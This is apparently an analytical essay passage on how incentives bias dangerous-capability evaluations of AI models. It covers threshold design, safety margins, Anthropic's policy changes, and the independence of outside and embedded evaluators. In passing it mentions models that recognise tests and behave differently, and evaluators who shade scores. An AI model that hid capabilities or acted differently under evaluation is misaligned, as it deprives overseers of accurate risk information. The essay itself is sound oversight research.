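Splitting cases of a harm among several vague labels can hide it, even when every case is reported. Suppose that 9 of 100 patients on a drug become suicidal, compared with 1 of 100 on a placebo. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But if a coder divides the nine cases evenly among "mood lability", "agitation" and "hospital admission", each label gets only three, and the difference from placebo under each could easily be due to chance. An AI evaluator could hide a dangerous capability in the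 same way by recording some of a model's successes as "partial credit" and others as "possible scoring error".

New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. The company settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, and the trial's original investigators have denied misreporting it. Deciding whether an event is suicidal takes judgement, and the people who reanalysed the trial had set out to correct the published record, so they may have had a bias of their own. But they could make their case only because the forms still existed. If an evaluator deletes a model's full output and keeps only the grades, nobody can check whether the grades were right.

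### How well the safeguards work

Researchers register a trial by publicly recording it and its planned outcomes before it starts, so that others can notice if results go missing or the outcomes change. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post the results on a public register. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared register entries with journal articles for 202 trials that had results in both. The register entries gave complete counts of serious adverse events for each group in 99% of the trials, and the journal articles gave them in 63%. Since the trials were the same, the difference is probably because the register's form has fields for these numbers.

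The form is less useful for milder events, since only 13% of the trials listed all adverse events there. Golder and colleagues add that many sponsors do not post results at all. Registration also protects only against changes to the plan. If Merck's account is right, VIGOR's researchers followed a plan that was lopsided from the start. A register would not have corrected the labels in Study 329 either, because it would have published the count for "mood lability".

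In some trials, a committee of blinded experts reviews possible events and decides which are genuine. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study of ten large heart trials in which such committees made little difference, perhaps partly because outcomes such as death are hard to misjudge. Many committees also review only the events that unblinded doctors send them. They can reject false alarms but cannot add events that the doctors missed, so they have the same weakness as an evaluator who reruns only positive results.

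Independent data monitoring committees review results while a trial is running and can recommend stopping it if patients are being harmed. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, recounts that Merck withdrew rofecoxib after the committee for the placebo trial recommended stopping. Merck thus lost a major product because of a judgement by people outside the company.

These committees have also contributed to the problem. By Schnitzer's account, VIGOR's committee chose the cut-off date that excluded the three heart attacks. Stopping a trial early can also spoil the evidence. Nissen criticises the organisers of ADAPT, a trial of painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease, for ending it without rigorous procedures and leaving data that nobody could reliably interpret. These single cases show what a committee can do, but not how often one catches a harm that the sponsor would have missed.

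### What AI evaluators could copy

The blind grading described earlier would be the easiest safeguard to adopt. Software could remove the model's name from its transcripts and mix them with transcripts from older models. Hiding the threshold would be just as easy. Someone counting critical failures in Anthropic's virus protocol test, for example, doesn't need to know whether the limit is 4.5 or 1.8. Graders may recognise a model by its style, so the organisers should ask them to guess which model wrote each transcript. If they guess right more often than chance, the blinding has partly failed.

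The older models could also serve as a control group. If unblinded staff graded the same transcripts and scored every model lower than the blinded graders did, that would suggest the unblinded staff are stricter. If their scores fell further below the blinded graders' for the new model than for the old ones, that would suggest bias, as it did for the treated patients in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials.

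A compulsory results form would be cheap and could cover the records listed earlier, including any tests and set-ups the evaluators abandoned. To avoid the problem with VIGOR's dates, the plan should also set the same final date for tests that could embarrass the developer and tests the developer hopes to advertise. A committee whose members have no stake in the release could review the scores as they come in.

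Elicitation is much harder to blind. Someone improving a model's prompts and tools has to see the scores to know whether the last change helped. Software could show them only the change since their first attempt, such as "up 8 points", and hide the starting score and the threshold. They would then know what works without knowing how close the model is to triggering an obligation. But they will often read the model's answers as well, and an expert can tell from those that the model is becoming dangerous.

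Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have more influence over the result than a trial assessor does. An assessor can misjudge whether a wound has healed but cannot change the wound, whereas an evaluator who stops looking for better tools lowers the model's actual performance on the test.

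## How the design of thresholds changes the incentive

The safeguards borrowed from clinical trials are meant to keep the evaluator's incentive from affecting the result, but they don't change the incentive. The wording of a threshold can change the incentive, because it determines what a developer gains when a test finds nothing.

### Who has to prove what

A rule can require action if the evidence shows that a model is dangerous, or it can require action unless the evidence shows that the model isn't. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but evidence about AI models is often unclear.

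In the effort model's example, a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability, a positive finding costs the developer $200 million, and a miss causes $10 billion of expected harm. If safeguards prevent the harm, they are worth their cost whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. If a rule requires safeguards unless the developer gets the chance below 2%, the developer needs a sensitivity of about 95%, which takes 30 days of elicitation. If the developer stops after 7 days without finding anything, the chance of danger is still 18%, so it must pay the $200 million. If it searches for 30 days, it pays only if it finds something, which lowers the expected cost of safeguards to about $57 million, not counting wages. Under a rule that required proof of danger, stopping after 7 days would cost the developer less than searching for 30.

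This works only if someone checks the claim of 95% sensitivity. Otherwise, the evaluator's incentive to search too little becomes an incentive to exaggerate how well they searched.

Anthropic (2026) calls the range between the two standards of proof the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could reduce the ambiguity, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

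From October 2024, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The company could therefore activate its May 2025 safeguards without proof of danger. But such a rule also gives a company more to gain from ruling out a capability as the required safeguards become more expensive, which is the pressure Karnofsky described. Anthropic also found that "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for persuading governments or other companies to act.

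A dispute in 2026 shows how much can depend on the burden of proof. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI's own contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two "seems plausible".

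METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it (Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A rule that applied only once a crossing was proved would not have applied in July, but a rule that applied unless a crossing was ruled out would have.

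### Safety margins

Elicitation usually recovers only part of what a model can do, so a developer that waits for a score at the dangerous level will act too late. Suppose models become dangerous at a capability of 60 and evaluators recover 80% of a model's capability. A model that has just become dangerous then scores 48, which is enough to set off a trigger at 45 but not one at 50. The 15-point safety margin between 45 and 60 is large enough as long as evaluators recover at least 75% of the model's capability.

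The margin also stops some harmless models. With 80% recovery, a trigger at 45 stops the harmless models whose true capability is about 56 to 60. If evaluators recovered a model's full capability, the same trigger would stop every model from 45 upwards. A fixed margin therefore gives the developer a reason not to improve its elicitation, unless the trigger rises as its methods improve.

A safety margin, which lowers the trigger, corrects for an underestimated score only if the size of the underestimate stays the same when the trigger moves. It should stay the same if the evaluators simply lack time or skill. But an evaluator who wants to avoid a positive finding aims for a score below the trigger, wherever it is set. If the trigger drops from 50 to 45, a score of 48 is no longer low enough, so the evaluator needs a 44 and may get it by testing the model with one fewer tool. This can also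 happen unintentionally, because a sincere evaluator who stops testing when the score looks comfortably low will stop at a lower score if the trigger is lower.

A larger margin still makes manipulation harder to hide. To get below a trigger of 30, the evaluator would have to report a score of 29 for a model that others can get to score 48. This discourages shading (lowering a score to avoid a trigger), but only if someone else is likely to repeat the test.

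Choosing the size of a margin has been difficult. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the next threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that it did not design its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

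The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one. Instead, evaluators had to match the efforts of likely attackers and estimate informally how future improvements would affect the results. An informal estimate reflects the uncertainty better, but outsiders can more easily hold a company to a number.

### One large step or several small ones

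If crossing a single threshold costs $200 million, a few points on a test can determine whether the developer has to pay it. A developer or legislator could instead divide the cost among several thresholds, for example by requiring extra monitoring at the first and restricted access at a later one.

Splitting the cost across several thresholds does not by itself reduce the incentive to lower scores. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an evaluator can lower a score by up to 4 points. With one threshold that triggers a $200 million cost, the true score has a 4% chance of being close enough above the threshold for the evaluator to bring it below. The expected gain is 4% of $200 million, or $8 million. With ten thresholds of $20 million each, the chance rises to 40% but each success saves only $20 million, so the expected gain is still $8 million. In general, splitting a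 cost C into n equal steps makes a successful adjustment n times as likely but reduces the saving to C/n.

The result changes if each act of shading has a fixed cost f, such as the penalty for misreporting multiplied by the chance of discovery. The evaluator then gains C/n − f each time, and shading is no longer profitable once C/n falls to f. The table assumes f is $25 million.

| Number of steps | Cost of each step | Chance that shading would work | Expected gain if shading is free | Expected gain if each act costs $25 million |
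|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | 4% | $8 million | $7 million |
| 2 | $100 million | 8% | $8 million | $6 million |
| 4 | $50 million | 16% | $8 million | $4 million |
| 8 | $25 million | 32% | $8 million | $0 |
| 10 | $20 million | 40% | $8 million | Shading would lose money |

Small steps also help if the cost of shading grows with how far the score is moved. If each point of shading costs $20 million, an evaluator would move a score by up to 10 points to avoid a single $200 million step, but by no more than 1 point to avoid a $20 million step. The same number of models would get shaded scores, but those scores would be much closer to the true ones.

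Neither argument works as well for unconscious bias. A penalty doesn't deter someone who doesn't know they are biasing a score, and the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment favoured their side even when they were paid a flat fee. Some safeguards are also hard to introduce in steps. A developer can monitor a tenth of its users, but protecting a tenth of a model's weights from theft is useless. And if the steps are closer together than the test's margin of error, the step a model reaches will depend on chance.

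In October 2024, Anthropic reduced the consequences of finding that a model could replicate and adapt by itself. Such a finding had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but under the new version of the policy it triggered more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic did not add larger steps later, because it had also decided that this capability did not need the stronger safeguards. For AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements. Anthropic had made the same suggestion in February and had not yet acted on it.

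### Anthropic removes the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened the link between finding a dangerous capability and having to act on it. Since 2023, it had been committed to pausing training or delaying a release if its safeguards were not sufficient for its models' capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that general commitment. It separated what Anthropic planned to do by itself from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do, and said the company could not commit to doing the latter on its own.

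The new version kept the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons but turned protection against theft by state-backed attackers into a recommendation for the industry. It also removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, along with the written case that crossing it would have required. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold.

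Even the old commitment, from the policy's second version on, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the change as a shift in the starting point, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if others did not match them to weaker ones that it strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

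Anthropic argued mainly that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest security standard was not currently possible. Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research centre GovAI, also report Karnofsky's argument that the old rule discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, which could have misled the public about the risk.

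Anthropic could have solved this problem more quietly by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet. The company rejected that option because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

### What Risk Reports add

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of its test results. Each report covers publicly released models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. It must state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold, whether Anthropic meets its own recommendations for the industry, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the argument depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

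Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. It has also commissioned reviews voluntarily, which allowed METR to say publicly that the August report had understated the acceleration.

Readers still could not check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Ding models the same motive for withholding a warning. Anthropic has also narrowed access inside the company. In version 3.0 it promised the full reports to all regular staff, but in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted copies to the rest.

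### Did Anthropic trade safety for candour?

The effort model can show when a milder rule is better. Suppose that under the old rule the developer searches for 7 days and finds half of all dangerous capabilities, and its response to each finding prevents all the harm. Under a milder rule, it searches for 23 days and finds 90%. The milder rule then prevents more harm only if the developer's response to each finding prevents at least 56% of the harm. If the developer would have used its escape clause to avoid acting on half of its findings under the old rule, 28% is enough.

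Critics think the new policy may not meet even a low standard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. He thinks the threat of having to stop pushed the company to invest in safeguards, and that public goals are a weak substitute. He also objects that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

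Mowshowitz nonetheless thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who accepts that staff had made the commitments sound more binding than they were. But Thomas considers the new policy better, partly because fixed thresholds had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics".

Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports, but he worried that without a clear threshold, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that alarmed people. Splitting one large threshold into many small ones has the same drawback, since people may pay less attention to each.

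Williams and Freund were at first fairly negative about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, but became more positive. They think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. But they had never expected it to pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a commitment it would not keep. If Anthropic had kept both the commitment and its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk from competitors' models, "even when it wasn't" true, so the bias would have moved to the judgement of how much risk its models added.

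Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 gives some support to the argument about incentives. Zinner reports that the company told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI research, and on 10 November that it had met it. Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic mainly to security research, more monitoring of its own development work and further reports, many of which it already planned. Anthropic had less to lose from a positive finding, and it declared one even though it based the decision on what it expected from future models and did not think, though it was uncertain, that its newest released model had crossed the threshold.

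Other explanations are possible. AI progress may have accelerated, and METR had published its review five days before the declaration. Anthropic also announced the finding in a prospectus, where leaving out a known risk can lead to lawsuits from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

On 30 November Anthropic showed that it could slow down without its old rule by pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*). Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. This probably does not count yet, since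 the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

### Obligations that don't depend on the result

A developer gains nothing from a low score if it must apply the same safeguards whatever the score. In the effort model, the developer then bears C whether or not it finds a danger, and its share of the harm gives it a reason to search for one.

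The disadvantage of unconditional obligations is that developers must pay for them even when a model is harmless. Out of ten models like the one in the example, about three would be dangerous. Requiring safeguards for all ten would cost $2 billion, compared with $600 million if a perfect test identified the three that needed them. Covering all ten may still be worthwhile, because each missed dangerous model would cause $10 billion of expected harm. A universal pause would be much harder to justify, so unconditional obligations are most practical when they are cheap, as reports and basic monitoring are.

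Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would also limit how fast companies could develop AI. The first three requirements could apply whatever the tests find. But if the speed limit depended on a measurement such as METR's 1.97, the company would again gain from a slightly lower number.

### Fixing a threshold and changing it

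If a finding has consequences, a developer can limit its own discretion by choosing the tests and triggers before it sees any scores. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

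Developers may not honour even a precise threshold. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. Mowshowitz would like developers to honour thresholds even then. This will sometimes lead a company to add safeguards it doesn't need, but evaluators have a reason to find exceptions if their company allows them.

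Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research repeatedly.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (2.1) | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, or dramatically accelerating the growth of AI systems |
| February 2026 (3.0) | One level: compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| April 2026 (3.1) | Clarified that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
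| July 2026 (3.4) | Clarified that a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

The last two changes excluded cases that a reader might otherwise have counted. The July change took effect a week before the date on which METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and a steady pace might simply continue. It also published the changes and its reasons. But a developer worried about the result would have had the same reasons to narrow the definition.

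The threshold for novel weapons changed on 26 May 2026, shortly before Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 was below it. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team. The new one requires a model to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new wording is stricter in another respect, because it covers weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19, while the old one required far greater harm.

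Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. That makes changes visible but does not stop a developer from making one when a model is close to the threshold. A better rule would apply a new threshold only to models whose testing starts after the change. For the next model or two, the developer could also report the verdict under both definitions, as Anthropic did when it published the old and new limits for its virology test. If the old threshold was too strict, the developer would pay for one unnecessary set of safeguards before the new threshold applied.

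## Separating the evaluator from the consequences

Even with well-designed thresholds, some findings will still have serious consequences for the developer. Developers or lawmakers can then assign the test to someone who would not bear those consequences. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute already test models that belong to other organisations. But an outside evaluator who needs the developer's permission to run the next test could lose it by reporting an unwelcome result.

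### Six parts of independence

Whoever selects or pays the evaluator can reward leniency by hiring it again. A low fee also limits how much work the evaluator can do, as it did for Gujarat's pollution auditors. Control over access matters even if the evaluator is honest, because a team that gets one week with a model that refuses most requests will probably report a low score. Whoever can block publication controls what the public learns. Someone has to decide how to respond to a finding, and company leaders can accept an outsider's result and still do nothing. Evaluators also have their own careers to consider, because the companies they test want to hire people with their skills.

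| | Internal team | Third party invited by the developer | Evaluator embedded in the company | Government or centrally assigned tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Company leadership | The developer | The developer, which may also approve each person | An agency or central body |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer, donors or both | The developer, donors or both | Taxpayers or a central fund |
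| Who controls access | The developer, which usually gives its own staff the most | The developer | The developer, which gives more than other outsiders get | The developer, unless the law gives the tester a right to access |
| Who may block publication | Company leadership | The developer, if the contract allows it | The developer, if the contract allows it | The government |
| Who decides what a finding triggers | Company leadership | Company leadership | Company leadership | A regulator with legal power, or else company leadership |
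| Where evaluators may work next | Another team or a rival | An AI company, another evaluator or government | The company where they are embedded, among others | An AI company, which may be one they tested |

Government testers often lack the legal powers that would make them independent, even though they look like the most independent option. In the United States, developers give the government access voluntarily. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, lists the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with METR and Apollo, as evaluators without enough time and access to test models rigorously.

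The European Union may give its testers more access. Draft EU rules would let official evaluators inspect a model's weights and the systems that run it, with every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The AI Act mentions only access through APIs (the interfaces that customers' software uses) and "further appropriate technical means". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, commented on the draft in April 2026 and welcomed the added detail, partly because it would reduce the risk of long court battles over access.

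A government can also have a stake in the result, because it may want to use the model or fear that delay will help a rival country. It can keep its findings secret too. Kessler cited an evaluation to justify the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic but did not tell Congress the results.

In the effort model, being outside the company isn't enough to make an evaluator search thoroughly. A third party doesn't pay the developer's $200 million for safeguards, so its C is the value of the work it might lose. Suppose a positive finding makes the developer 20 percentage points less likely to invite the evaluator back, and that future work is worth $5 million, so C is $1 million. The evaluator also bears very little of the harm from a miss. If a miss has a 5% chance of becoming public and would then cost the evaluator $10 million in lost funding, sL is $500,000. That is less than C, so the evaluator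 still does best by searching as little as it can.

If a central body assigned the work regardless of past findings, C would fall to zero. With the earlier values for p and λ, the first day of searching would be worth about $14,000 to the evaluator, and each later day a little less. If a day of staff time and computing cost $10,000, the evaluator would stop after 4 days, with a sensitivity of only 33%. Separation removes the evaluator's reason to avoid a finding but provides little reason to look for one, so it needs to come with a required amount of elicitation or with pay for accuracy, as in Gujarat.

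### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's rule-out for Claude Opus 4.6 was independent in some of these respects but not in others. Anthropic decided what to show METR. METR is funded by donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does receive access to models and free use of them from AI companies.

The official review began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared unpublished material with a small team at METR. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could read the text before publication and redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers about any redactions. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It made no redactions and did not use the veto.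 METR aims to limit such control to redactions in future.

A developer's veto over publication can matter even for the reviews it doesn't block. Suppose 30 of 100 reviews would be critical and the developer blocks half of those. Readers would see 85 reviews, of which 15, or 18%, are critical. Each published review would be honest, but together they would make the developer look better than it should.

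Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This made Anthropic's veto much weaker than that of a developer that can hide a review's existence, because people would have asked why if the review had never appeared.

Evaluators may also soften their criticism so that the developer has no reason to block it. There is little sign of this in METR's review, in which METR openly criticized Anthropic's evidence. METR also published both versions of the review, and recommends the original over the one that assumed Anthropic would make corrections. Readers can see that the expected corrections removed two of METR's objections, one significant and one minor.

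The review had no formal power over what happened next. By the time it appeared, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

METR negotiated different terms that spring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they "had no editorial control" over the public version. The opening summaries of METR's two November reviews of Anthropic describe similar terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The summaries do not mention a general veto.

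### AEF-1 and its loopholes

If each evaluator negotiates its own contract, readers have to work out how independent each report is. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025 to make this easier. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum's founder and chair is Transluce, a non-profit research lab that tests AI models. One of AEF-1's minimum conditions for independence is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators also complete a checklist, including whether their staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

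The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. It bars them from taking payment that depends on their findings and from doing significant other business with any frontier AI company. Evaluators should have full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board and the same access as its highly privileged employees. The company could redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and within a time limit. A general veto like Anthropic's would break these conditions. The signatories also want funding to continue after an unflattering finding, which would lower C in the effort model.

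Some critics doubt that the forum's members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities associated with effective altruism, and the evaluators those charities fund. Staff move between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded the organisations that inspected those companies.

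People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He then read the standard and wrote a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), listing five gaps.

Bak-Coleman objects most clearly to the checklist's question about employment, which covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time. It misses evaluators who recently left the developer, consulted for it or are discussing a job there. Scientific journals usually ask about past years as well, and *PNAS* goes back 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No". A researcher who had left OpenAI also worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention that earlier job.

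His second objection is that AEF-1 bars control by the developer but not by its competitors, though evaluators must disclose a competitor's shares. He also argues that the standard is too lax about family, friends and colleagues, cannot stop evaluators from worrying about future access, and lets donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed.

The forum could address the employment question by adding a few lines to the checklist. AEF-1 already has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and a job offer probably counts as one. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. But a standard is most useful for less careful evaluators, since careful ones will disclose such things anyway.

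Bias from wanting future access is harder to fix. Every invited evaluator hopes to be invited back, so recording that hope on a form is not useful. Removing the problem would require changing who selects the evaluator or guaranteeing later access.

The links Bak-Coleman draws between funders and evaluators could bias findings in either direction. An investor in AI companies might prefer reassuring results, while a charity that worries about AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Goodfire, one of the evaluators now embedded at OpenAI, has conflicts in both directions. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and might welcome a finding that embarrasses OpenAI, its rival. But The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Although Goodfire reportedly declined, that interest gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. These conflicts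 don't necessarily cancel out, and readers cannot tell which one matters more.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A model can cause severe harm while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can observe by testing the model. Apollo adds that models may recognise a test and behave differently.

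In dangerous capability evaluations, an evaluator working inside the company could also see which tools the staff tried, which results they rechecked and which runs they left out. It could then catch biased choices that don't show in a published score.

Several companies promised this kind of access in September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would have "employee-like access", and on 16 November the company announced pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilots cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They do not test whether OpenAI's models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, but their terms show what a developer will currently accept.

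Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the full report.

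Apollo Research has embedded six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the publication terms. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

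METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

These terms fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would discourage an employee from reporting that colleagues had stopped a test too early. OpenAI answered that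 evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The restriction on internal models also conflicts with the main argument for embedding. If the worst risks arise before release, as Apollo argues, the public will not learn from Transluce's report whether OpenAI has them under control. The board committee will, but it is part of the organisation under review. A regulator could receive the same report without revealing it to competitors.

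Embedding evaluators in a company can itself bias them, because people who work beside its staff for months may come to see the evidence as the staff do. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, advisers who never met their clients favoured them less than advisers who did, although that difference could have been due to chance. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for the government, and a plant's owner cannot choose or dismiss them.

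Some of the proposed designs would give embedded evaluators more influence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in decisions. A company could, for example, commit to treating a capability threshold as crossed when an embedded evaluator reports a positive finding, unless its board publishes a reason for disagreeing. The published terms of OpenAI's pilots include no commitment that strong.

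### Auditing the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent auditing profession for AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and decision-making, and state how much confidence readers should have in the result. The proposal has four levels of assurance.

| Level | What it would involve | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy reliance on what the company provides, with conclusions mainly about one system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
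| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company's systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembles the lowest level because its upper bound depended on OpenAI's unverified assurances. A level-2 audit would check at least some of those assurances. Until level 4 becomes possible, even a good audit could miss a result that a developer deliberately hides.

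To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships. They also want companies to engage auditors on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one. People moving between audit and industry jobs, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists cool-off periods among its protocols. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

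They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would have the final say on the new body's standards. This matters because an industry body that developers funded and staffed would have the same conflict of interest as an evaluator they pay. It could set an easy standard for every evaluator, so comparing evaluators would no longer expose the problem.

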